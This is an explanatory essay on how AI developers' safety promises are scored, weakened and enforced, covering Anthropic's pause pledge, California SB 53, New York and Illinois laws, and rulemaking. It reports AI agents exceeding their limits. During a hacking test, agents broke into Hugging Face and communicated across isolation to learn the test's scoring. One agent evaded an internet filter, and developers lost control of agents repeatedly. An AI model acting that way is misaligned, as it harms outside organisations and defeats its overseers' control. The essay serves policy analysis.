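In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each of those twelve frameworks on what it commits the company to, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

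Those scores look worse than they are because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that the AI industry has not yet reached. A better benchmark is the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion, which is three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing on internal audit and none included a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

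These percentages measure how strong the promises are, not whether companies keep them, so a company could score well while ignoring its framework, or score badly despite taking great care in private. Stelling and colleagues also could not judge whether a promised process was any good, so a company could earn points for setting capability thresholds that were far too high. Rankings also depend on the method. Their study placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also looks at evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

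Weak promises also make compliance harder to judge. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a measure or will take it "as appropriate", wording that is hard to violate. Elon Musk's company xAI broke a clearer promise, to share its test results, when it released Grok 4 without a model card. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber tests. The final version, published a month after the model's release, omitted these thresholds.

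Evidence from inside companies is rarer. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic prompting techniques that help reveal what a model can do. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but Anthropic itself found the lapses, judged how serious they were and rewrote the rule.

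### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to what a model could do. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when development gets ahead of safety work.

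Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that the first version of the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general pledge. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group contains Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. The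 company had previously committed to security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves for more capable models, but it now recommends this to the industry instead.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until it can match their precautions. The policy does not require a delay in a close race against a careless rival, although commercial pressure to cut corners would be greatest then. An April 2026 revision made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit.

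Anthropic's main reason is that risk depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the cautious company could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor quoted an executive telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

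Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive precautions or a pause.

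Critics reply that a pause pledge is valuable because keeping it requires a sacrifice. If Anthropic stopped work, governments would have strong evidence that it took the danger seriously. Williams and Freund doubt that a report describing unacceptable risk while defending a release would be as convincing. They also fear that other developers will weaken their own frameworks without adopting the new reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi says that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, though he thinks admitting the change was better than breaking the commitment silently. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first, but came to prefer an openly weaker policy to a pledge they had never expected Anthropic to keep.

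The Risk Reports make Anthropic's decisions easier to examine, especially because they can cover models used only inside the company. Outside experts who review a report can publish their criticisms if they protect confidential information. But the original version required outside review only in narrow circumstances, and Anthropic otherwise grades its own progress.

Whether this counts as a breach depends on how one reads the exception. The distinction matters little to anyone who had relied on the pledge, because Anthropic withdrew it before it became hard to keep. The company had kept the less demanding part of its policy by activating its third safety level in May 2025, which included filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and it says the costs were reasonable. The case suggests that a company will keep a voluntary promise while doing so is manageable, and may revise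 it when competition makes it harder to keep. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion in its policy, where it writes that outside bodies with authority over all relevant frontier developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Five months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, its main rival, OpenAI, stopped some of its own training. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their hacking abilities. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.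 About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then began a wider pause, which also covered testing and use of the most capable models with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised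 limits in internal tests.

Other companies held back too. Anthropic was already limiting access to Mythos, although Fortune reports that it gave another 150 organisations access in June. In the summer, Anthropic found that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It then halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

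No regulator ordered any of these steps. They weaken the broadest version of Anthropic's argument about competition by showing that a company can pause work without waiting for its rivals, but they do not show that it would accept a long pause while a rival overtook it. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and on 3 September the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework. OpenAI also mostly stopped after something had gone wrong, whereas safety frameworks are meant to make companies stop beforehand. The shelved release comes closer to that aim, because internal tests revealed the problem before customers had the model.

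The companies also took these steps under some legal pressure. California's SB 53 already required OpenAI and Anthropic to follow their own published frameworks, and both could expect questions from legislators. Because the companies were subject to both laws and voluntary codes, the incidents are poor evidence that voluntary codes fail where laws succeed.

Whether companies kept their promises matters less than the fact that those promises largely did not cover the immediate failure in July, when agents escaped from the test itself. Most frameworks concentrate on a few known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and on what happens once a model passes a threshold. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that no company had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and that plans for preventing loss of control consisted mostly of research still to be done. The gap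 was visible months before the attack, but nothing in the voluntary system forced a company to close it.

Immature containment practices explain much of the first failure, since two developers with different policies both had trouble containing agents during hacking tests, and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. Immaturity is a weaker explanation for the September incident, because OpenAI already knew that its agents could escape. Anthropic also took a long time to find breaches dating from April, which suggests a lack of outside checks, since an independent monitor might have noticed them sooner. Overall, the incidents reveal gaps in what companies had promised more than they reveal broken promises.

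Companies have since offered more outside scrutiny. In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators with that access could check practices that neither Wang nor Stelling could see, if the companies let them publish what they find.

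### When a promise becomes enforceable

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose broken promise amounts to deception under section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

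If a developer advertises that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release and then skips the tests, its statement is false, and a business that chose the product for its safety could reasonably have relied on it. The FTC would have much more trouble proving deception if the developer had written that it "aims to" test models "where appropriate". A developer that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it is in a stronger position than one that breaks the promise while still displaying it on its website.

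Facebook's case shows how the FTC can make a company's privacy promises legally binding. The FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about how it handled their data, and in 2012 it finalised a settlement order that prohibited further misrepresentations. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. A first deception case usually ends in an order rather than a fine of that size, so the threat of a large fine is much stronger once a company is under an order.

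Separately, US securities law allows regulators and, in many cases, investors to sue a company that misleads investors about a safety practice that matters to the value of its shares. But both kinds of law protect people who relied on the statement. Someone harmed by a pathogen that a criminal made with a model's help has probably never read the developer's safety framework, and would need a different legal claim. Liability can also encourage companies to promise less. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to lawsuits, but regard this as part of being accountable.

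Contracts avoid some of these difficulties. A bank that buys access to a model can write the developer's testing and incident-reporting promises into the agreement, with a right to claim damages or cancel if the developer breaks them. The bank then doesn't need to prove that anyone was misled. But the bank can agree to drop the clause for a lower price, and outsiders usually have no right to enforce it.

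Governments can do the same on a larger scale through their procurement rules. An agency could require every bidder to have a safety framework, follow it and submit to an audit. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly made a false claim for payment could owe the US government three times what the government lost. These conditions reach only companies that want public contracts, and they work only while officials care more about safety than about getting the product quickly or cheaply.

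### A statute without penalties in Japan

Japan has passed an AI law but left companies' duties largely voluntary. The Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology (the AI Promotion Act) took full effect in September 2025. Most of it concerns the government, which must draw up a national AI plan and issue guidelines in line with international norms. The prime minister heads the body responsible for the plan.

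Article 7 requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures, but the act contains no fine for refusing. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance or advice. This gives them a legal basis for asking a developer what happened, which a purely private code would not. It does not let them order the developer to run a test or withdraw a model. A company that ignores the advice breaks no specific safety rule in the act, although Japan's existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply.

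## What do state statutes require of AI companies?

California, New York and Illinois can seek fines against the largest frontier developers, whereas Japanese officials cannot fine a developer that ignores their advice. But the companies write most of the promises that the three states enforce.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that settled its final wording (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois then enacted SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the third state law built on the same template.

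### One template, three laws

The three laws share most of their definitions. New York and Illinois adopted California's compute threshold, and all three states count later fine-tuning towards it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

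The table draws on the text of SB 53 on AGORA, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois column follows the engrossed bill, which predates final passage.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Same, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research is exempt | Same as California |
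| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Same, without the whistleblower rules; file a disclosure statement every two years and share the regulator's costs | Same as California; file a yearly disclosure statement, pay a fee and hire an outside auditor every year |
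| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services polices disclosure statements | Attorney General; the state's emergency management agency polices disclosure statements |
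| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Power to make further rules | Only to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's | To implement the act and to consider extra reporting or publication duties | To accept an equivalent federal standard, if it includes audits, and to set the form of disclosure statements |

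California requires a developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York court might therefore expect more than a general description, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks required by the two states identical.

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a disclosure statement, which mainly lists the company's owners, offices and contacts. A developer that doesn't file one owes $1,000 a day. The requirement is a little like a licence, but neither law lets officials refuse a statement because a model is dangerous.

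Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo a yearly outside audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* identifies as the first that any US law requires of them. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the company has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls, but does not decide whether a model is safe to release. The company must then publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

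### Which promises become enforceable?

Each law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics. These include how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses precautions, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. None of the laws specifies where to set the thresholds, which tests to run or which precautions are enough. The laws are a form of management-based regulation, with a penalty for companies that do not follow their own plans.

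If a company's framework includes a promise of outside testing before release and the company skips it, California's Attorney General only has to show that the company made the promise and broke it. The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone was likely to be misled, as the Federal Trade Commission would in a deception case. But this gives companies another reason to use the hedged wording that Stelling and colleagues found in many frameworks, since a statement that a company "may consider" outside testing leaves the Attorney General almost nothing to enforce.

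Promises made elsewhere are harder to enforce. Breaking one of the Seoul commitments does not by itself make a company liable under SB 53. However, all three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, including in a blog post or an interview. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company that separates its documents this way may keep its more ambitious promises out of the framework it expects the state to enforce. The Attorney General could challenge that separation, because SB 53 broadly defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

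California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing staff with safety responsibilities for telling the authorities about a violation or a substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports a problem monthly updates on the investigation. Without such protections, officials would depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

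### Can a company lawfully weaken its framework?

All three laws let a large developer weaken its framework without permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that raised a threshold because a rival had done so would comply if it published the change on time and gave that reason.

The company still has to cover all ten topics, and its justification must not be misleading. It probably cannot excuse a breach by rewriting the framework afterwards, because it already had a duty to follow the framework when it acted. The laws are less clear about the period between adopting a weaker version and publishing it. A company that relied on an unpublished revision could face the argument that the published framework was still binding.

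Under SB 53, the state can enforce a promise in a company's framework while the promise stands, but it cannot stop the company from withdrawing it. For example, if Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been its SB 53 framework, the company could still have dropped its general pause pledge in February 2026. It would have had to publish the new policy and explain the change, and it did both.

### The standard of care that California rejected

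SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Developers could not have lowered this standard by writing a careless safety plan. A developer that followed such a plan exactly could still have broken the law, whereas it would generally have complied with SB 53.

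CSIS notes that the bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to model developers.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. A basic use of a large model would have faced strict requirements, while a more dangerous small, specialised model would have escaped them. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. He then had a working group study how to govern AI and recommend best practices (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025).

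Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the veto left companies that build extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions, and that nobody could enforce their voluntary commitments. Another reply is that new dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the largest models, whose developers can best afford to test them.

Newsom's objection about size would apply to SB 53 too, yet he signed it a year later. That law also selects models by the computation used to train them, and the legislature acknowledges in its findings that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future. The biggest change was that the duties became lighter, which suggests that they mattered more to the earlier bill's fate than its scope did. The phrase "due care" remains in SB 53 only in the findings, where the legislature observes that safety will partly depend on it.

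New York made a similar change. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes the earlier text, which prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such prohibition. Negligence law still applies in both states because neither statute relieves developers of duties under other laws. An injured person may therefore be able to argue in court that a framework was careless, even though the state cannot seek a penalty for that under its AI law.

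### SB 53's first year

The public cannot yet tell how well incident reporting works in California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing yearly anonymised summaries until 1 January 2027. Outsiders therefore have to rely on companies' publications, watchdogs' allegations and the Attorney General's actions.

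An early allegation came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having a high level of cyber capability. The watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by omitting safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, which its framework promised at that level. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because companies write these frameworks themselves, they can benefit from unclear wording when accused of breaking them.

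The attack on Hugging Face in July raised a different problem, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that normally means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less damage can qualify only if the model used deception to get around its developer's controls. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and have happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

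Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July attack met that definition. Many smaller escapes probably did not. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September, OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing them. The statutory deadlines, whether 15 days or 72 hours, do not apply to incidents outside the definition.

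California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. He then subpoenaed OpenAI about other cyber incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

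According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California's complaint alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint also alleges that unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. It states that OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

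OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The older laws offer remedies that are not in SB 53's penalty clause. Bonta is asking for a court order that would change how OpenAI develops and tests models, and for any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the fines would total $200,000 per defendant, though it could also count misleading statements separately.

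Both claims rest on law that predates SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle also support an unfair competition claim, because unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices. Florida's Attorney General has also asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless third parties oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. These cases support the argument that general law can apply to careless developers without a special AI statute. But they came after the attack, and the claims may take years to resolve.

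### What legislatures do well and badly

Statutes have advantages over voluntary codes. Elected members vote on them in public. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that California's Senate approved the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8. A company cannot withdraw from a statute as it can from a pledge. A statute can also take effect before an agency has written any rules, and SB 53 was in force about three months after Newsom signed it.

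A statute can still change quickly. New York amended the RAISE Act about three months after Governor Hochul signed it and nine months before it was due to take effect. The original act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the biggest companies, so these developers may worry more about publicity or a court order.

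California's legislators also have a financial reason to avoid driving developers away. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This is a reason to doubt that elected legislators always vote in the interests of the people at risk, though it does not prove that the companies dictated the text of SB 53, which the legislature passed in 2025.

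Legislators also relied on outside expertise. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project) as the bill's source. Amendments on 5 September 2025 gave the act its present form, eight days before the Senate's final vote. Members could draw on the working group's June report but had little time to examine details such as the definition of an incident.

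Those details are hard to correct because only the legislature can change them. It can sometimes act quickly. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that by the start of October Newsom had signed two more bills intended to strengthen AI safeguards. He had also issued an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. Still, for each correction, legislators must find time on the calendar and bargain again.

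On this evidence, statutes work well for duties that should change little, such as publishing a framework, reporting incidents and telling the truth about risk, but less well for technical definitions that lawmakers may have to revise after each unexpected development.

### Free speech, federal lawsuits and a failed bill in Utah

Companies could challenge these laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts usually accept laws that require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its own products, under a test the Supreme Court set out in *Zauderer* (1985). They are stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies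 to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to take a position on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. California could answer that the law only requires companies to describe their own procedures and test results. That answer is stronger for test results than for a company's judgement of how likely a catastrophe is. The law lets companies redact information to protect trade secrets and security. If a court struck down one provision, the others would remain in force.

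The federal government may also challenge state AI laws. CSIS reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to do so in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order does not itself displace any state law. Displacing one would take further action by an agency or a court, or a federal statute.

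The task force could argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such limit. SB 53 therefore looks more vulnerable to this argument. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though it mainly affected farmers in other states, so a burden on out-of-state companies is not enough by itself to invalidate a state law.

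Political pressure can stop a bill before any court considers it. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed the bill and did not think amendments could fix it. The bill did not pass before the session ended in March. Utah's Republican legislature had more reason to avoid a dispute with a Republican president than Hochul, a Democrat, who had signed the RAISE Act soon after Trump issued his order.

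## What changes when a regulator writes the rules?

If California's legislators had let a state agency define a critical safety incident under SB 53, the agency could have revised the definition after the attack on Hugging Face without a new vote. This flexibility is the usual argument for delegated regulation, but a regulator must also follow a procedure, which in the United States can take years.

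### From a statute to a binding rule

Suppose Congress passed a statute that required frontier developers to test their models before release and empowered an agency to list the tests. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the steps that normally follow. The agency studies the problem and publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone can comment. The agency considers the comments and publishes a final rule. A company harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or unlawful. The agency would generally have to repeat these steps to replace an outdated test.

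A White House office also reviews the most economically important rules, which typically adds several months, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. Agencies can skip some steps if they have "good cause". In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait before a rule restricting sales of advanced chips to China took effect.

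In the United Kingdom, an enabling Act gives a minister the power to make regulations, usually through a document called a statutory instrument. The minister's department drafts the instrument, often after a consultation, and puts it before Parliament. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses have to approve the instrument. Under the negative procedure, it stands unless one of them rejects it, normally within 40 days. Members can rarely amend the text, so they usually have to accept or reject it whole. The House of Commons last rejected an instrument in 1979. Courts can quash regulations that go beyond the enabling Act, although they cannot strike down the Act itself.

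Some Acts also give ministers powers to amend Acts of Parliament by regulation. Lawyers call these Henry VIII powers because Parliament gave that king's proclamations the force of law. If a British AI Act contained a compute threshold, a narrow power could let a minister change the number, while a broad one could let the minister rewrite the developers' duties.

### Are delegated rules faster than statutes?

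GAO examined 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, issued between 1981 and 2010. On average, OSHA took 93 months, nearly eight years, to produce one. A standard on scaffolding took 19 years. The fastest, which updated the limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances, took 15 months, but a court later struck it down.

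Public comment accounts for less than half of the delay. On average, OSHA took about 54 months to publish a proposed rule and another 39 months to finalize it. OSHA needed much of the time before the proposal for research, because courts require it to show that every affected industry can meet a standard and afford to do so. Its researchers usually relied on employers to volunteer for workplace visits. Designing an industry survey and getting White House approval for it took at least a year.

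OSHA is an unusually slow regulator. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that it takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a standard, though even the EPA's average would then be about five years. An AI regulator would also have fewer companies to study, and its statute could require them to hand over test results. But a list of AI tests might be obsolete by the time it takes effect, while a scaffolding rule is still useful if it arrives late.

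Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or the courts set timetables for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. But the deadlines may not explain the whole difference, since Congress also exempted OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine.

| What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OSHA standards, from start to final rule | 93 months on average |
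| OSHA standards, from proposal to final rule | 39 months on average |
| OSHA standards with a set timetable, from start to final rule | 55 months on average |
| South Korea's AI decree, from the passage of the Act to the final decree | About 13 months |
| New York's RAISE Act, from signing to amendment | About 3 months |
| China's generative AI measures, from draft to final version | About 3 months |

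New York's legislature changed its AI law in less time than OSHA took to issue any of the 58 standards that GAO examined. That comparison makes legislatures look faster than they are, because it leaves out bills that never pass. GAO's averages have a similar flaw because they exclude standards that OSHA had not finished, including one on silica dust that it had been working on since 1997.

Delegated rules are therefore not always faster than statutes. They usually are in the United Kingdom, where ministers can bring regulations into force within weeks. In the United States, they are most likely to be faster when an agency uses an existing power to change a number or list, because most of the research is already done. Developing a new rule can take longer than passing a statute that legislators already agree on.

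A regulator can't always keep a rule current by changing a number. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best, according to *Legal Considerations*. An AI regulator could have the same trouble with a compute threshold if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less computation.

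Congress has tried several ways around the delay. In 1970 it told OSHA to adopt existing industry standards within two years, without public comment. This quickly gave OSHA a rulebook, but most of those standards had not changed four decades later. OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but as of a 2012 GAO report, OSHA had not issued one since 1983 because it found the required evidence too hard to gather. The most useful approach may be the general duty in OSHA's statute, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. In 2009 OSHA used this duty to cite a retailer after a holiday crowd crushed one of its workers, although OSHA had no rule on crowds. A similar duty in an AI statute would let a regulator act against an obvious danger that its list of tests did not cover.

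### Wording a power that US courts will uphold

Congress could enact a clause reading "The AI Safety Commission may regulate frontier models to keep them safe." Developers who disliked the commission's rules would then have several ways to challenge them in court, because the Supreme Court has made it harder for federal agencies to rely on broad wording.

A legal challenge could begin with the undefined term "frontier models". For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy included motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued,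 arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition. Today a court would choose the interpretation it found more convincing, and judges could do the same with "frontier models".

Congress can avoid most of this uncertainty by telling the agency to define the term. Under the *Loper Bright* opinion, excerpted in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*, a statute can give an agency discretion, and courts then determine the limits of that discretion. Courts still review the agency's policy choices within those limits deferentially, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations of Law* (2024).

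A federal statute would also need to let the agency change both the number and the type of measurement used to decide which models are covered. The final version of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but it fixed a second condition in the statute, a training cost of more than $100 million. If computing became cheaper, a dangerous model could have cost less than that to train and fallen outside the law, whatever compute threshold the agency chose.

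Relying on the word "regulate" to grant power is also risky. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a power to "regulate" imports during an emergency did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the six justices in the majority agreed that regulating does not normally include taxing. Three of them also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for actions of extraordinary economic or political significance. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The three dissenters thought the statute gave clear permission.

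A decision to block the release of a leading AI model could affect billions of dollars of investment, so its developer would probably invoke the major questions doctrine. Congress should therefore list the commission's main powers, such as requiring tests, inspecting records and blocking a release. If Congress wants developers to fund the commission, it should explicitly authorise a charge. Regulators that rely on old statutes are in a weaker position, because courts are suspicious when an agency claims a major new power under a decades-old law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was open to this objection because it based reporting duties for developers on the Defense Production Act of 1950. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

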